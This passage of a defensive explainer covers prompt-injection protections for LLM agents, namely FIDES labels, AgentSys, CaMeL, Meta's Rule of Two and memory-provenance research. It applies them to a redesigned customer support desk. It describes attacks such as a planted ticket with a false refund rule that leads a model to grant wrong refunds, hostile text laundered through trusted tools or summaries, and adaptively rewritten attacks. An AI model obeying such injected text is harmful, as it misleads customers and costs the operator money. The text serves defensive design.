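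One untrusted e-mail in the conversation would make every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted fields as variables, as in Willison's pattern, while the model still sees the trusted fields. If the model needs information from a variable, it can query a quarantined model and limit the type of the answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and create the calendar event. The agent first checks whether there is a request and can receive only yes or no. If yes, a quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a second variable, which goes to the calendar without entering the agent's prompt.

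FIDES includes the type of the answer in the label. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, while free text can contain a new instruction. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes or no but reject an untrusted sentence.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column counts successful attacks after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring errors.

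| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks, and the variables recovered some of the lost tasks. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks under the policies and the ordinary agent 42%, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of this loss is intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the variables. Using the reasoning model o1 instead raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel environment from 41% to 68%.

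The zeros depend on what the policies forbid. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues read cases like these and found attempts that the policies had blocked, actions that the policies allow (such as a Slack message without a link), and attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. An altered text could still mislead its readers. The confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent copies into a tool call, but not what an observer can infer from the calls themselves. For example, if an agent e-mails a supplier only when a secret stock figure is low, the supplier can infer from the e-mail that stock is low.

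### AgentSys gives each tool result its own worker

An ordinary agent adds every tool result to its context window, so it rereads an injection at each later step. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on an undefended agent. In tasks with four tool calls, injections succeeded 60.5% of the time when placed in the first result, 15.4% in the second, and never in the fourth.

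In AgentSys, the main agent declares which fields it wants, such as a name and an e-mail address, before it calls a tool. The raw result goes to a worker, a separate model call that sees neither the user's request nor the main agent's history. The worker extracts the fields and returns them as structured data, and the application discards the rest. If the worker tries to use another tool that could change something, a validator model decides whether to allow it. The validator sees the user's request and the tool calls so far, but none of the raw results. If the validator refuses, another model deletes text that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again.

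The researchers tested AgentSys and CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% | – |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

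CaMeL would probably have done better in this comparison with a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, which is small. Its privileged model has to write a correct program, which Willison notes takes a sophisticated model. AgentSys keeps more of the agent's usefulness but offers no security guarantee. The declared types guide the worker but aren't enforced. The main agent's code checks only that the answer parses as structured data, so a field for a name can hold a command. When another model repeatedly rewrote the attacks, their success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking.

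The trade-off is less favorable for stronger models. On GPT-5.1, AgentSys lowered the attack success rate from 3.8% to 0.3%, but lowered the task completion rate from 84.8% to 74.9%. That may be worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably not for one that sorts e-mail.

### The Rule of Two

A team can find the most dangerous model calls without building any of these systems. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in a session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. For example, a travel assistant that reads the web and knows a user's payment details should ask before it books.

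Model B at the support desk has all three, because it reads customers' tickets, has access to the payment system and orders refunds. B would be safer if it stopped reading tickets, lost its access to payments, or needed a person's approval for each refund, though each change has different drawbacks.

Meta's first diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can't change anything important. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's definition, the desk's refund function counts as a sensitive system even though it holds no secrets.

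The rule applies to a single session, and Meta lets an agent start a new one with an empty context window. But a retrieval store or memory can carry untrusted text from one session to the next. If an agent saves part of a web page on Monday and reads it on Thursday, Thursday's session contains untrusted input even though its context window started empty. The application can apply the rule correctly only if the saved text is still labeled as untrusted.

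### Labels that survive saving and summarising

*MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES deletes its labels at the end of each run. MemLineage attaches them to the memory entries instead. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) shows what can go wrong without stored labels, using the example of an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast and copies it into an operations report three days later. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, saves the labels with the memory and reloads them in the later session.

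An attacker can also exploit a system that loses the label recording where a claim came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests a memory that limits how much a low-trust source can change. A false claim from the web that a project had moved to a different database always fooled an ordinary memory but never the limited one. When the same claim arrived through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, it took on the tool's high trust level and succeeded every time. The success rate fell to zero again when the claim kept the trust level of its original source. This last result assumes that the labels work, and the paper leaves tracking them through every tool to future work.

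Summaries are harder to control than deliberate saves. An agent with a memory module decides what to store, so a program can check each decision. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that compaction has no such decision to check, because every long session needs a summary and the model must read the whole window to write it. The platform can treat the whole summary as untrusted if any part of the window was, but one hostile e-mail would then stop the agent from taking any consequential action for the rest of the session. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) calls this an open research problem, since models lose trust labels when they paraphrase and strict labels block useful work. An operator could reduce the conflict between security and useful work by having the model write two summaries in separate calls, one from the user's messages and one from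 outside text.

An agent can still use untrusted memories, as long as they can't justify risky actions. The firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a record of each memory's source and history when a model condenses it, and checks that record before a risky tool call. The agent may then use an old web page to answer a question, but not as a reason to make a payment.

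An operator also needs a safe way to raise a label. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the channel a text arrives through sets its level, and whoever writes the text can lower that level but never raise it above their own. In *PerMIT* (2026), untrusted text becomes trusted only after the system displays it and the user confirms it. The system then saves a new copy of exactly the text the user saw, and the original stays untrusted. This prevents an agent from showing a harmless summary and storing something else.

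These labels don't measure truth. A customer's ticket may report a real fault before the staff know about it, and a help article may be wrong. In the database test, the limit that blocked the false claim also blocked a genuine correction from a low-trust source.

### The support desk, redesigned

The new desk separates the model that orders refunds from everything that customers write. It uses a fourth model, D, to write replies.

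| Model | What it reads | What it returns | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The new ticket | One of eight issue codes and an order number | Nothing else |
| B | A's two values, the order record and help articles that staff have approved | Refund, refuse, or pass to a person | Order a refund for that one order |
| D | The ticket, the help articles and, for technical questions, other customers' old tickets | A draft reply | Nothing else |
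| C | The draft | Send or hold | Release or stop the reply |

A returns typed fields instead of a summary. Ordinary code accepts them only if the issue code is on the list and the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The code must get the customer's identity from the website login, because A could read a false name in the ticket. Customers who write without an account have to confirm through the email address on their order, which adds a step for them.

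The refund function makes its own checks whatever B decides. It compares the purchase date with a thirty-day limit that staff keep in a table, and it refuses a second refund or an amount above the price paid. It sends refunds of more than $100, and a customer's third refund in three months, to a person. The desk may not need B for simple returns, since a few lines of code can compare two dates. B is useful where staff have written exceptions into the articles, such as for faulty goods, but the function then needs a separate limit for each exception.

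Typed fields also let the team test the hand-off completely. For a customer with four orders, A can return at most 8 × 4 = 32 valid combinations, which limits its influence over B to five bits. The team can run all 32 and look at the worst result, which would be impossible with a free-text summary. The fields help only if they stay narrow. Adding a "notes" field would restore the free-text hand-off, including the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents that CaMeL protected individually.

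The drawback is that some customers' problems don't fit the codes. A customer may write that a parcel arrived late because the courier had the wrong address, that one of two machines works, and that they would accept a voucher. Model A has to choose "other", and a person has to read the ticket. Sorting a few hundred old tickets into the proposed codes before setting up the desk would show how many end up in "other".

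### One planted ticket in both versions

Suppose an attacker submits the ticket with the false one-year rule to each version, and another customer later asks to return a coffee machine bought nine months ago.

| Stage | Old desk | New desk |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket arrives | The form saves it with the help articles | The form saves it with a customer label, in a collection that B can't search |
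| The customer asks for a refund | A writes a summary | A returns "return request" and the order number |
| B looks for the rule | The search finds the planted ticket in 30% of such cases | The search covers only approved articles |
| B decides | B follows the ticket in 40% of the cases in which it reads it | B has no reason to pay, and the refund function rejects an order older than thirty days |
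| The reply | It may state the false rule, and the desk saves it | The application inserts the decision and the thirty-day rule as fixed text |
| Effect on 500 questions a month | About 60 wrong decisions | No late refunds because of this ticket |

On the new desk, the attacker does no better with their own old order, because the purchase date decides the outcome. A ticket with a hidden command for A also achieves less, because A has no field for passing the command on, and the code rejects an order number that belongs to someone else.

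### Harm inside the limits

The planted ticket is still in the store, and D can retrieve tickets when it answers technical questions. To reach other customers, an attacker could write a ticket about a common fault and claim that the manufacturer repairs it for free if the customer calls a certain number. D may then repeat the number. The desk can have code remove phone numbers and links that aren't on an approved list, as Willison recommends for links, but code can't filter out bad advice about cleaning a machine this way. Meta also says that its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

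A hijacked model can still make a bad choice among the actions it is allowed to take. A command in a ticket might make A return "faulty goods" when the customer has only changed their mind, and the desk may allow more time for faults. The attacker gains little from this, because a customer can lie about a fault without any injection. Hostile text in a help article is more dangerous because it affects everyone. If a member of staff copied a hostile paragraph from a supplier into one, B could refuse valid refunds or grant refunds within thirty days to people who had only asked a question. The desk also needs a daily limit on total refunds, because two hundred accounts that each obtained $90 would cost it $18,000 without any request reaching a person.

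Human approval limits a hijacked model only if people check what they approve. In 2023 Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Debenedetti and colleagues list this kind of user fatigue among CaMeL's weaknesses. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that approvals which people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". It adds that nobody can check every output when many agents work in parallel.

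Human approval works better when few requests need it. If the $100 limit sends 30 refunds a month to a reviewer who spends four minutes on each, the work takes two hours. Reviewing all 500 would take 33 hours, and the reviewer would soon approve most of them without really checking. The approval screen should show the order date, the price and the rule that applies, all taken directly from the database. A summary written by a model could let the attacker's text influence the reviewer too.

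The desk can measure how carefully its reviewers read by mixing in fake requests that obviously break the rules. If a reviewer approves 5 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of bad requests that get through is 11% to 47%. That result would be a reason to send each reviewer fewer requests, or to have the refund function check for the most common grounds for refusal.
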